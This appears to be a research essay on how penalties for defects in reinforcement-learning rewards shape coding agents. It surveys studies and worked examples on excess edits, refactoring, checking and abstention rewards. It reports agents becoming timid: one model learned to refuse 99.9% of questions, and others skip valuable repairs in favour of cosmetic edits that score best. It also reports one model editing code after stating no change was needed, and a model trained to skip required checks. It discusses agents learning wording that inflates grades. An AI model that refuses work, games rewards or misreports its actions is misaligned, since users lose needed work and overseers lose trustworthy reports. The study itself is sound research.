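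On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. Most of the extra edits were harmless or even useful, since 61% were to tests and 13% to documentation. Another 21% were to code. Excluding test files, the agents changed only 1.09 times as many lines as the developers. In the average agent patch, 11% of the code blocks were unneeded, compared with 14% in the average developer patch.

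That comparison seems to favour the agents, but it depends on tests that miss a lot. Goel and colleagues therefore had a language model write small programs to run the changed code with and without each block that the tests could pass without. Removing the block changed the program's behaviour in 89% of cases. By a second, stricter standard, a block of this kind counted as needed only if the developers' fix behaved the same way. The unneeded share was then 7.5% for agents and 3.0% for developers.

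The stricter standard favours the developers, however, because it treats their fix as correct. A developer's block counts as unneeded only if removing it has no effect that the small programs detect. When the researchers instead counted any block that affected behaviour as needed, the unneeded share was 2.2% for agents and 3.0% for developers. So agents clearly write longer patches, but it is much less clear that they write more unneeded code.

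Of the agents' blocks that weren't needed to pass the tests, 45% changed the program's behaviour in a way that the developers' fix did not. A reward based on the tests can't account for these changes, but a customer might notice them weeks later. Agents' merges already need verified follow-up fixes somewhat more often than human ones, so a late penalty that made agents leave out such edits could help.

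Getting an agent to leave out the right code may be difficult. The researchers asked 17 of the models to justify each part of their own patches and drop whatever they couldn't justify. By the stricter standard, about a third of the code blocks the models dropped were needed, and the models missed almost two-thirds of the unneeded blocks. Even so, 98.2% of the patches still passed the task's tests.

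On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, code made up 58% of the extra edits, and models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. Every patch in the study had solved its assigned task, so the results can't show whether an agent would have avoided that task if free to choose another.

### Ten requests to refactor

Refactoring gives an agent more freedom, because a request to tidy up code has no obvious end. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026), a simulated novice developer asked an agent to refactor each program ten times without saying what to change or why. The programs were 50 short, clean implementations of standard algorithms and ten highly graded student projects, all in Java. The experiment tested five models, for a total of 3,000 requests.

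The agents left the code unchanged after only 454 of the requests, or 15%. On the short programs, the total number of line changes before an agent first declined to edit ranged from about 8 times the length of the original program for Sonnet 4.6 to 31 times for GPT-5.4. These totals include lines added, deleted or altered, and count a line again each time it changed. On the longer student projects, the range was 0.5 to 0.9 times the original length. Standard measures of complexity and maintainability improved after the first request but barely moved after that, while the parts of the programs became more dependent on one another.

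An agent that stops early may start editing again. On the short programs, Claude Opus 4.8 first declined after about three requests, sooner than any other model. As the requests continued, it resumed editing and changed a further 6.7 times the original length. On the student projects, it edited the code in 71.7% of the turns where it wrote that no change was needed. Jiang and colleagues found these statements with a keyword search, which could also count turns where an agent called one part of the program finished and then edited another, so the true rate of contradiction may be lower.

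The paper describes the simulated developer in this experiment as semi-adversarial. The developer kept asking, and an agent that does what its user wants is not obviously at fault. The results are therefore better evidence that agents give in to repeated requests than that they would make these edits on their own.

They also show that extensive editing can achieve very little. On the short programs, a tool that compares program versions classified only 7% to 21% of the changes as recognised kinds of refactoring, such as renaming, moving or extracting a function. Much of the rest was ordinary rewriting inside existing functions, or new functions and classes. But the programs were clean to begin with, so the agents had no valuable restructuring to avoid.

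### Checks that made no difference

Agents also overdo their checks. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, gave four leading models 48 tasks, such as running a particular test or making an edit and verifying it. In one version, the instructions stated how much checking the task required, such as a single run of a named test. In the other, the agent had to work this out. A program then replayed the agent's commands and looked for extra work, such as repeating a test that had already passed or running tests outside the scope of the request.

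| Model | Runs with excess work, amount of checking stated | Runs with excess work, amount not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.6% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.7% | 78.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.4% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.4% | 97.9% |

In about half of the runs without a stated amount, the agent ran the project's full test suite. This excess testing had almost no effect on whether a run succeeded, but successful runs that included it took about 1.5 times as long as the same model's other successful runs of the same task.

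A reward for success can't discourage an agent from rerunning a required test that has already passed. The agent will succeed whether it reruns the test or submits its work, so both actions earn the same reward, and training on that reward won't favour either one. Luo and colleagues call such a point a silent fork.

The researchers then tried to train a 4-billion-parameter model to stop doing excess work. They first used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a successful run without excess work and 0 for anything else. In 71% of the groups of attempts at tasks with no stated amount, every attempt scored the same, so the model learned nothing from them. After 12 rounds, the rate of excess work had not fallen. They then used pairs of actions from the point where a run first became excessive, and trained the model to prefer the action that did just enough. This reduced the share of excessive runs from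 70.3% to 58.9%.

The result most relevant to defect penalties comes from an earlier round of that work, in which every training pair discouraged extra checks. The model also began to skip checks that the task required, and submitted without them in up to 11.9% of runs on one set of tasks. On tasks like those in its training data, it followed all the instructions in 70% of runs, down from 99%. Adding pairs that discouraged skipping a required check eliminated both problems.

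In the experiment, training the model in only one direction taught it to do less in general. A penalty for defects is also one-sided if nothing in the reward favours valuable work. The parallel is loose because the experiment used a small model and immediate labels, and because skipping a required check is careless, not timid.

Some of this extra checking may also be useful. Running the full set of tests made no difference to the tasks in the experiment, but in a real project it could reveal that a repair to the payment code had broken the refunds page. The study leaves out cases in which the right amount of checking depends on how much harm a failure would do. Some of the checking it counts as excessive is the kind that a defect penalty is supposed to encourage.

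### What kinds of refactoring do agents do?

If agents already preferred cosmetic work, that preference should be visible in the refactorings they make in real projects. The revised version of *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 51,412 refactorings in agents' commits to open-source Java projects. For 32,611 of these, the commit message stated an intention to refactor. The paper sorts this group into three levels and compares it with figures for human developers from an earlier study. In the table below, a signature is the part of a class, method or field that other code relies on, such as its name and inputs.

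| Level | What changes | Example | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Signatures only | Renaming a method | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Medium | Signatures and the code inside | Moving part of a method into a new one | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Low | Only the code inside | Renaming a local variable | 27.6% | 24.4% |

The differences are small. The paper's first version, based on 15,451 refactorings, reported a much wider gap at the high level, 43.0% for agents and 54.9% for humans. Anyone who cites the study as evidence that agents avoid ambitious refactoring may be relying on those older figures.

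The level names can also be misleading. Renaming a method counts as high-level because other code has to use the new name, but it may be as cosmetic as renaming a variable. The medium level includes many of the changes that reorganise a program, and it produced the clearest measurable gains, with a median reduction of about 15 lines in class size. Agents and humans were almost equal at that level.

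Two other findings give some support for a cosmetic bias. Renaming variables and changing their types were the agents' most frequent single operations, at 7.6% and 6.8%. Agents and humans differed more sharply in their stated purposes. Removing duplicated code was the main purpose of 1.1% of the agents' refactoring commits, compared with 13.7% for humans, and making code reusable was the main purpose of 4.6%, compared with 12.9%. However, a language model assigned the agents' purposes, and Horikawa and colleagues acknowledge that maintainability, the label for more than half of the commits, was often a catch-all. Some work on duplication may have been given that label.

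Even a clear preference for small refactorings could have several explanations. The people using the agents may have assigned them routine tidying and kept the redesigns for themselves. About 89% of the commits came from one agent, OpenAI Codex, so the pattern may be specific to that product. There is also no sign that these agents learned from defect penalties, so the refactorings can't show how such penalties change an agent's choices.

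### Eager and timid at the same time

An agent can do too much and still avoid risk. Suppose the online shop's agent responds to the double charges by renaming thirty variables, rewriting the comments and adding tests for a page it hasn't changed. It runs the full test suite four times and submits its work, but two processes can still pick up the same order. This agent is far too eager if judged by the number of lines changed or checks run, but it is also timid because it skipped the one repair the team needed.

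None of the studies above would have detected that choice. Four set the agent a definite task or gave it code that was already clean, and the fifth counted the refactorings agents made but did not establish what else they could have done. To detect timidity, a researcher would have to offer the agent a choice between a valuable but risky change and something safer.

Today's over-eagerness is also roughly what one would expect from today's test-based rewards, since they don't penalize an extra edit that breaks no test. A penalty for defects found weeks later would give the agent a reason to avoid unnecessary edits, so the behaviour of agents trained without one is weak evidence of how agents would respond to it.

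The habit of editing may not be deeply ingrained either. On projects whose bug was already fixed, GPT-5.4 mini correctly abstained from editing 36.5% of the time, and a change of instructions raised that to 88.5%. Instructions work differently from training, but if a few lines of text can largely suppress the habit, thousands of penalties might remove it.

An eager agent might be less prone to the hot stove effect, because it attempts risky edits often enough to correct for unlucky early results. Those extra attempts don't help under a flat merge reward, where the cosmetic edit actually scores best.

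A defect penalty might at first look like a complete success. Under the flat merge reward with a penalty of 10, suppose the agent repairs the shop's lock but adds needless edits that raise the chance of a defect from 5% to 8%. The expected reward is 0.2. Leaving out the needless edits raises it to 0.5, which is good for both the agent and the team. Also leaving out the repair and submitting only a rename raises it to 0.9. Patches would get shorter and defects rarer at both steps, so a developer who tracked only patch length and defect rate would see steady improvement even after the agent had stopped repairing the lock.

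## How much useful work is lost, and why does the reward not show it?

When the shop's agent merges a faulty change, the project's history soon gains a revert or a follow-up fix, and a developer can often trace the fault to a specific commit. If the agent instead leaves the order-handling module awkward to work on, everybody who edits it later loses a little time, but the history doesn't record that loss. A reward based on the history therefore counts much of the harm from edits but almost none of the harm from not editing.

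### Two gaps in the record

The benefits of preventive work never appear as events. If the agent repairs the faulty lock in March, it prevents the double charges in December, but no system logs the charges it prevented. Human developers also have difficulty showing the value of such work. *A Field Study of Refactoring Challenges and Benefits* (Kim, Zimmermann and Nagappan, 2012) surveyed 328 engineers at Microsoft, one of whom asked, "How do you measure the value of a bug that never existed". The engineer added that refactoring is hard to justify to managers because nobody can put an immediate value on it. In 57% of the responses about when they refactor, engineers cited an immediate, visible need rather than long-term benefits.

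Neglected work produces events, but nothing connects them to the agent. If the agent declines to repair the lock, the December charges still happen and the support team logs every complaint, but SZZ, the blame algorithm, will attribute the defect to whoever wrote the lock years ago. If the fix only adds lines, which is a natural way to repair an omission, SZZ has no earlier version to trace.

An agent that does refactor could lose L for an old bug it only moved, because versions of SZZ may still flag refactorings as the source of bugs (Campos Neto, da Costa and Kulesza, 2018, *The Impact of Refactoring Changes on the SZZ Algorithm*).

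A developer correcting the reward should fill only one of these gaps for each change. Giving the agent 8 for a refactoring and 0 for leaving it undone creates the same incentive as giving 0 for doing it and −8 for leaving it undone. Filling both gaps would make the refactoring look worth 16, and the agent would take risks that the project should refuse.

### The project with the change and without it

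The value of a change is the project's outcome with the change minus its outcome without it. Suppose the shop's team will do 40 more tasks in the order-handling module. Each takes 1 unit of work in the old code and 0.8 in the refactored code, so the total is 40 units without the refactoring and 32 with it. The refactoring saves 8 units, which is the benefit in the earlier example, or 6.5 after accounting for defects.

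The attempt that did the refactoring gets no credit for the 8 units of work saved. Under a flat merge reward, each of the 40 later changes gets 1 whether it took 1 unit of work or 0.8. If the reward also deducts for effort, as Cursor's does in simulation, each later attempt scores 0.2 more, but by then a newer version of the model or a human may be doing the work. Even the newer version would not learn from the extra reward that refactoring is worthwhile, because in GRPO all the attempts in a group would start from the refactored code, so the extra 0.2 would leave their advantages unchanged.

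To calculate the 8, the team needs both totals, but the project produces only one. A log of past merges can't supply the other, because outcomes exist only for changes that somebody made. Estimating it from similar changes in the log can go badly wrong when the agent has been choosing its own work. Suppose it has refactored only small, well-tested modules, where the chance of a defect is 5% and the benefit is 2. Even if those benefits were recorded perfectly, the average refactoring in the log would be worth 1.5 after defects, and the log would contain nothing about the order module, where the same kind of work is worth 6.5.

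Comparing the module before and after a refactoring is not much more reliable. Teams often refactor a module because they are about to change it heavily, and 46% of the engineers in the Microsoft survey said they refactored in the context of bug fixes and new features. The later tasks may therefore be harder than the earlier ones, which would hide the saving.

If the agent occasionally refactors difficult modules, a developer can give those rare cases extra weight. An agent that does so 1% of the time will produce about ten cases in 1,000 opportunities, so each must represent a hundred. If each case has a 15% chance of a defect, about one in five sets of ten cases would contain no defects and make the work look perfectly safe. As the agent becomes more timid, the cases become rarer and estimates based on them get worse. Weighting can't help if the agent stops refactoring these modules completely,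 because there are no cases to weight.

### The same task on two histories

Researchers can get around the missing outcome by running the same later task on two versions of a project. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, starting once from the code the developers had written by then and once from the code the agent itself produced in the earlier tasks. The instructions, tests and limits are the same both times, and the agent never sees the tests.

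Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of results. Agents solved the later task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2), and the rate dropped for all ten combinations of system and model. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance variation between runs is an unlikely explanation. If success also required the tests from earlier tasks to pass, the rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%.

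Pan and colleagues considered two possible reasons. One is code debt, where the agent's code is harder to build on even when it works. The other is inherited test failures, where the next session starts from the agent's earlier code, which already fails its tests. Code debt should slow later work even when every earlier test passes, so they divided the pairs by whether the agent's starting code passed those tests.

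| Agent's starting code | Pairs | All tests pass at the end, from developers' code | All tests pass at the end, from agent's code | Difference in solving the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

When the earlier tests passed, the agent did about as well from its own code as from the developers'. Some of the agent's earlier changes might have completed the next task in advance, so the researchers also removed the 10 pairs where this had happened and 18 they couldn't check. In the remaining 619, the agent did 2.7 points better from its own code, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1. This is good evidence against a large code debt, at least in the third of cases where the earlier work had succeeded. Those cases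 were easier than the rest, since the agent also succeeded more often in them when it started from the developers' code. We can't tell from this comparison whether code debt builds up in harder cases.

Unlike ordinary projects, SWE-Maintain also records neglected work. In 28% of the starting points with failing tests, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. The study doesn't distinguish between choosing to leave the code alone and trying to change it but failing. Either way, the missing work counted against the agent, because every task had its own tests and the researchers kept running them. The shop's project has no test that would fail if the order module were never restructured.

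One of the paper's examples shows how a cautious edit can pass every test and still create work later. Claude Code, using a DeepSeek model, had to make a scheduling library run on Python 3, which lacks some names that Python 2 used. The developers had defined those names once for the whole module, but the agent changed only the places that its task used. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next one. By the third task, newer code in the module relied on the shared definitions, and 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version because the names didn't exist. A penalty based on SZZ would probably miss the agent's part, because the repair would add the missing definitions as new lines and the agent didn't write the lines that crashed.

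### Does earlier work help later tasks?

Pan and colleagues left pure refactorings out of the benchmark because the tests for a task have to detect a change in behaviour, so their results can't show what a refactoring is worth. The sequences are also short, and in the shop's example, two later tasks would reveal only 0.4 of the refactoring's 8 units.

The study found some sign that earlier work can make a later task easier. For the 619 pairs, the researchers measured how much the agent's earlier change overlapped with the functions the next task needed to modify. Among tasks the agent failed when starting from the developers' code, an overlap one standard deviation larger was associated with 2.2 times the odds of succeeding when it started from its own code. Among tasks it completed from both starting points, the same increase was associated with 14% fewer tokens. That saving is fairly close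 to the 20% assumed for the shop's refactoring, but the comparison is loose because the researchers measured where the agent made a change, not whether it improved the code's structure. They treat the analysis as exploratory, and the result about the odds of success is based on 53 successes.

Neither the number of excess lines in the earlier change, nor how far it strayed from the files the developers had edited, nor the complexity of its new code predicted whether it would hinder the next task. This makes it hard to estimate the missing benefit from the code alone, without running later tasks on it.

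In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan a larger study that relies on measurements of that kind. They will have agents redo fixes that developers made before 2021, drawing on about 628,000 issues from 450 mature open-source projects. They will compare technical debt, the extra future work caused by shortcuts in the code, between the two sets of fixes and track how it grows from release to release. They expect it to grow faster with agents. The paper is a registered report, which sets out the method before the researchers collect results, so it has no findings yet. The study will use indicators such as duplication and complexity to represent debt, and these may not correspond to the time that later tasks take. It also includes only tasks that developers completed, so the results will provide little evidence about useful work that nobody attempted.

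### What refactoring gains and what it breaks

The 8 units are invented, and a real refactoring may be worth much less. The best-known evidence of a benefit comes from Kim and colleagues' study of a Windows team that spent several years reducing dependencies between the system's binaries (its compiled files). Between Windows Vista and Windows 7, post-release defects fell by about 12% more in the quarter of binaries that the team had refactored most often than in modified binaries on average. The most refactored binaries also gained fewer new dependencies than the binaries that developers had modified most often.

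This is a correlation, as the paper says, and the team's expertise or the features added in Windows 7 could explain some of it. The refactoring was also unusually well prepared. The team mapped the dependencies before changing anything, built its own tools, and set up automatic checks to stop other teams from undoing the new structure. An agent that quickly restructures one module may not get the same result.

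Other studies have found conflicting effects of refactoring on defects. Kim and colleagues cite Ratzinger and colleagues, who found that defects fell after periods with more refactoring, and Weißgerber and Diehl, who found that bug reports often rose after refactoring. Horikawa and colleagues cite Cedrim and colleagues, who found that fewer than 10% of refactorings removed a recognised design problem and more than 30% introduced one. In Horikawa and colleagues' own data, agents' refactorings did not consistently reduce the number of design problems either. Many refactorings that a timid agent skips would therefore be no great loss. Large refactorings may be the exception. Horikawa and colleagues also cite Szoke and colleagues, who found measurable improvements only after extensive, systematic refactoring, the kind that a defect penalty would discourage most.

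The risks are easier to count. In the Microsoft survey, 77% of the engineers mentioned the danger of introducing subtle bugs. Bavota, De Carluccio and colleagues, in *When does a Refactoring Induce Bugs?* (2012), looked for such bugs in three Java projects. They identified 12,922 refactorings with a program and checked them by hand. For each refactored class, they then used SZZ to find out whether developers later fixed a bug in lines last changed between the same two releases as the refactoring. Developers had done so for 15% of the refactored classes, which happens to match the chance of a defect assumed for the shop's refactoring. The table shows what four of the 52 kinds of refactoring would earn if each refactored class were a separate merge.

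| Refactoring | Classes | Share with a linked bug fix | Flat merge reward, L = 10 | Benefit needed if a defect costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract an interface | 128 | 4% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Rename a method | 1,158 | 15% | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Move part of a method into a new one | 374 | 21% | −1.1 | 2.1 |
| Move a method up to a parent class | 15 | 40% | −3.0 | 4.0 |

At these rates, an agent with a penalty of 10 would earn more reward by leaving the code alone in three of the four cases. The project would gain from a change in any of the four if the benefit exceeded the figure in the last column.

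The measured rates are probably too high, however. Renaming a method seems unlikely to break a class 15% of the time. Developers usually make other changes to a class between two releases, and the study would link a bug in any of them to the rename. Bavota and colleagues acknowledge that the link doesn't establish a cause.

They also report that refactored classes were generally no more likely to have linked bugs than other classes. This makes refactoring look a little safer than the data suggest, because in more than half of the releases listed, SZZ linked no bugs to any class, so no difference could appear. Among the releases with at least one linked bug, refactored classes had significantly higher odds about half the time. But the comparison group included some classes that had not been edited, and an unedited class is unlikely to acquire a new bug. For a defect penalty, it would be more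 useful to compare refactoring a class with making some other substantial change to it.

### Pricing the lost work

AI safety researchers call performance given up for the sake of safety an "alignment tax". Wiktionary's *alignment tax* lists the first known use as a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano was discussing how to make AI systems try to do what people want, and he used the term for the competence people had to sacrifice to get that. The term has since widened, and *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance from the expense of developing a safer model and from the delay before its release.

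Only lost performance matters here, and for a defect penalty it has a natural unit, the value of the useful work forgone for each defect avoided. Let V be the value of the work an agent completes, before subtracting any harm from defects, and D the number of defects. If the subscripts 0 and L stand for an agent trained without the penalty and one trained with it, the tax is

(V₀ − V_L) / (D₀ − D_L).

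The penalty is worth having if the useful work lost per defect avoided is less than the harm from one defect. For a single kind of change, that loss is the change's benefit divided by its chance of causing a defect. Skipping the shop's refactoring loses 8/0.15, or about 53 units, per defect avoided, and skipping the bug fix loses 60. A defect does only 10 units of harm, so skipping either change leaves the project worse off. For the cosmetic edit the loss is exactly 10, so skipping it leaves the project no better or worse off.

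Suppose the team now gives an agent 100 jobs: 60 bug fixes and 40 refactorings. The table compares an agent that does them all with three that have responded to a penalty in different ways. The careful agent tests its refactorings, which lowers their risk from 15% to 6% and takes 0.2 units of work per refactoring. The other two replace some or all of the jobs with cosmetic edits.

| Response | Defects | Value of completed work | Value forgone per defect avoided | Value after defects |
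|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does every job | 9 | 500 | – | 410 |
| Does every job, tests refactorings | 5.4 | 492 | 2.2 | 438 |
| Fixes bugs, replaces refactorings with cosmetic edits | 3.4 | 184 | 56 | 150 |
| Makes only cosmetic edits | 1 | 10 | 61 | 0 |

A team that looked only at defects would rank the last agent first, though its work is worth nothing once the defects are subtracted. The careful agent, which is the best for the project, would come third. The agent that replaces refactorings forgoes about 56 units per defect avoided, the same as if it had skipped jobs at random. Avoiding the riskier jobs saves nothing extra in this example because they are also the more valuable ones.

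The merge rate is misleading in the same way. One engineer at Microsoft said that refactoring burdens reviewers because it touches more lines and files. Agents' documentation changes also merge more easily than their complex ones. If maintainers accepted 95% of cosmetic edits, 85% of bug fixes and 65% of refactorings, an agent that attempted every job would have a merge rate of 77%. One that avoided refactorings would reach 89%, and one that made only cosmetic edits would reach 95%.

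The agent controls the denominator of both rates, which is the number of changes it submitted or merged. A job that it declines or replaces with something easier therefore isn't counted. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* calls the worst case a "Max Tax", where a system loses all of its performance by being made safe. A coding agent that never changed anything would introduce no defects, but it would also do no useful work.

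Breaking the defect rate down by kind of change would reveal some of this. In the table, the agents that turn to cosmetic edits are no more careful than the one that does every job. Their bug fixes still fail 5% of the time, and their totals fall only because they make fewer risky changes. Only the careful agent's refactorings became safer. A team could run this check on its existing records if someone can reliably tell a refactoring from a cosmetic edit. The check would show that the agent had not become more careful, but not how much the missing refactorings would have been worth.

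### How to measure the tax

To measure properly how much useful work the penalty prevents, a developer would train several copies of one model that differ only in the penalty, for instance 0, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 60. Each penalty would need more than one training run, since chance early failures can also make a learner cautious. All the copies would then attempt the same jobs. Some jobs would need a bug fix, some a structural change and some no edit at all, as in FixedBench, to measure needless editing as well.

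The mix of jobs has to stay fixed during the test. If each copy chose its own work, copies trained with heavier penalties would probably choose easier jobs, and the developer could not tell whether they had become more careful or more selective. A second test with a free choice of work would still be useful, because an agent has the most opportunity to be timid when it can choose its jobs.

A graph of the results should show defects on the horizontal axis and the number of needed changes completed on the vertical axis. Bug fixes and structural changes should have separate curves, since an agent could keep fixing bugs while it stops making structural changes. As the penalty gets heavier, the points move left at about the same height if the agent is becoming more careful, and left and down if it is avoiding work. A straight line from the penalty-free result to the origin shows what would happen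 if the agent skipped jobs at random. If a curve falls along or below that line, the penalty has only made the agent do less work.

Counting completed structural changes doesn't establish their value. To measure it, the developer could use SWE-Maintain's design and run the same later tasks on copies of the project with and without the refactoring. This could require many runs. Pan and colleagues needed 1,996 pairs to estimate a difference in success rates to within about 1.5 percentage points, and narrowing that to 1 point would take nearly 5,000.

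Savings in effort should be easier to detect. On the 325 pairs in which an agent succeeded from both histories, its median token use was about 3% higher when working from its own code, with an interval from roughly 3% lower to 8% higher. A refactoring that saved 20% on each later task, as in the shop's example, would have an effect that is easy to see, perhaps after only a few dozen pairs. But the comparison would leave out tasks that an agent could complete only after the refactoring, and refactoring may matter most for those tasks.

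## Which reward designs punish defects without paying for avoidance?

The most direct remedy is to reward each merged change according to its value, instead of giving every merge the same reward, and to penalize each defect according to the harm it did. In the shop example, this gives the refactoring an expected reward of 6.5, the bug fix 2.5 and the cosmetic edit 0, which is the order the team wants. The drawback is that someone has to assign a value to every change.

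### Rough values and inflated ones

The benefit estimates could be rough. The refactoring has a higher expected reward than the bug fix as long as its estimated benefit is above 4, half the true figure of 8. If a team sorted its jobs into three grades worth 0, 2 and 6, the expected rewards would be −0.1, 1.5 and 4.5, which is still the right order.

Inflated values do more damage because they can make a trivial change earn more than a real fix. Suppose reviewers grade a change by reading the agent's description, and a rename passes for a bug fix worth 3. The rename then earns 2.9 on average, more than the real fix. Training reinforces any wording that raises the grade, whether or not it is meant to deceive. The team can prevent this by grading each job when somebody reports it, before the agent has written anything. However, problems the agent finds itself, such as an awkward module nobody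 has complained about, would then have no grade.

The introduction to Google's book on keeping services reliable describes operations teams that required every launch to pass a review for problems that had caused past outages. Developers soon had fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates", and they split up products so that fewer features needed a review. An agent whose penalty depended on the label or size of a change could learn similar tricks.

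Penalties also need to vary with the severity of the defect. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the same book, compares two faults in an app for managing contacts. One sometimes stops profile pictures from loading, while the other shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. The second could justify taking the whole service down, even if both produced the same number of errors.

SWE-MILE, the training method of Cui and colleagues, includes a simple graded penalty. When the agent works on a bug report, the state of the code scores

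f − 0.5d − 0.1 (the last term only if d is above zero),

where f is the share of the failing tests that the agent has repaired and d is the share of previously passing tests that it has broken. In a project with 200 passing tests, breaking one takes off 0.1025 and breaking all of them takes off 0.6. The fixed 0.1 stops a single failure from vanishing among hundreds of tests. But a test for duplicate charges counts no more than a test for the colour of a button, so the number of broken tests is a poor guide to harm.

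GRPO can also undo the scaling, because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards for each task. If half the attempts at a task succeed, each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, whether the task is worth 3 or 8. A developer who wants valuable tasks to count for more has to skip that division, as Dr. GRPO does.

### Charging for work left undone

A developer can instead keep the flat merge reward and charge the agent for leaving a needed change undone. Let q be the chance that a repair succeeds and c the charge. Attempting the repair earns 1 − (1 − q)L on average and leaving it earns −c, so the agent does better to attempt it when

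c > (1 − q)L − 1.

With a penalty of 10, the refactoring succeeds 85% of the time and needs a charge above 0.5.

The developer can limit the penalty for making no change to tasks that definitely need one, such as old bugs with known fixes. Training also has to include tasks that need no change, like those in FixedBench, with a penalty for editing the code. Otherwise the agent would learn that editing is always right.

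The charge c has an upper limit because the agent can't be sure whether the code needs an edit. Suppose it fails to reproduce a bug and puts the chance that the bug still exists at only one in five. A needless edit loses 1. On average, leaving the code alone earns −0.2c, and editing it earns 0.2 × (1 − (1 − q)L) − 0.8. The agent leaves the code alone only if c is below (1 − q)L + 3.

| Chance that a repair succeeds | Charge needed for the agent to repair a definite bug | Charge above which it edits when the bug has probably gone |
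|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 3.5 |
| 85% | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 70% | 2 | 6 |
| 50% | 4 | 8 |

A charge of 3 works for the first three rows, but no single charge works for all four, because it would have to be more than 4 for the last row and at most 3.5 for the first. The team may not want the repair in the last row anyway, since a 50% chance of losing 10 is justified only if the repair is worth more than 5. To reproduce the value-based reward exactly, the charge would have to equal the benefit minus 1, which is 7 for the refactoring and 2 for the bug fix.

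The width of the range depends on how well the agent can tell whether a bug is still there. If it could always tell, the charge would have no upper limit. If it could never tell, any charge would make it edit the code in all such tasks or in none. The agents in FixedBench were closer to the second case, so a charge alone would probably have increased both needed and needless edits.

The closest experiment to such a penalty involves question answering. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and the reward for refusing varied. When refusing earned a fixed 0.05, a model that started without any example searches learned to refuse 99.9% of questions. Under Chow's rule, it should have refused only when its chance of being right was below 5%, yet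 the same starting model reached 49% accuracy when trained with no reward for refusing.

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which may explain part of this collapse. Early in training, a group of eight attempts might contain seven wrong answers and one refusal. The refusal then gets an advantage of +2.65, whether its reward was 0.05 or 0.5. A coding agent that often failed at first could learn in the same way to make no change.

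Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to set the reward for refusing separately for each question. They first measure the share s of attempts that an earlier version of the model got right, counting anything below 5% as 5%. Refusing then earns 1 − s^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.2, refusing is the better choice only if the model's chance of being right is below about 25%. If the model refuses more often than these estimates predict, the reward for refusing falls and can become negative.

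The table shows results for models that had first learned from a stronger model's searches. The wrong answers are what remains after subtracting right answers and refusals.

| Reward for refusing | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Set for each question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

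The fixed reward of 0.2 and the separate rewards led to almost the same share of wrong answers. Compared with no reward for refusing, the fixed reward prevented about 2.5 wrong answers for each right answer lost, and the separate rewards prevented about 7. This is good evidence for adjusting the incentive to each task, though it comes from one small model and a task without delayed penalties.

The method gives the largest reward for refusing where the model was initially weakest. Zhang and colleagues warn that this could lead a model to refuse more questions about groups and languages that its training data cover poorly. A coding agent might likewise keep declining work on the order module even after learning to do it. Measuring the success rates again during training would reduce this problem.

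Adding tasks that call for no action can have unpredictable effects on its own. When 30% of the training questions had no answer and refusing earned no special reward, the model that hadn't been trained on example searches refused 52.2% of test questions, compared with 1.8% for the model that had. A developer who mixed FixedBench-style tasks into training could therefore get too much abstention or almost none, depending on the starting model.

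### Comparing choices on the same task

Comparing attempts across tasks would discourage work on hard tasks. If the average reward over the whole project were 0.7, a typical bug fix, with its expected reward of 0.5, would fall below average even if nobody could have done it better. Comparing attempts only with other attempts at the same task removes this disadvantage.

Comparing attempts provides no learning signal when every attempt is timid. If four attempts all rename variables and survive, their rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all four leave the code alone and lose c, whether c is 0.5 or 50. A penalty for omission therefore can't bring back repairs that the agent has stopped attempting.

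The developer could tell the agent to restructure the module in one attempt per group. If rewards include the benefits, a successful refactoring in a group with three renames would get an advantage of about +5.9, and each rename would get about −2. The extra instruction makes that attempt slightly off-policy, so the developer would have to correct for it.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares individual steps with alternatives. After the agent attempts to resolve a bug report, a program picks up to four steps and restores the project to its state just before each one. The agent then takes a different action and continues to the end. The original step's advantage is the result of the original attempt minus the result of the replay. Suppose the shop's agent adds a check to one checkout page and fails the hidden tests, but passes them in a replay where it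 edits the lock. The step that added the check gets an advantage of 0 − 1 = −1, even if every attempt in the original group failed.

With this method, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, while ordinary GRPO reached 36.7% in the same time on the same hardware. In a smaller test, the gain disappeared when restoring and replaying the project took four times as much computation. The method would therefore be less useful for a project with a large database or many connected services.

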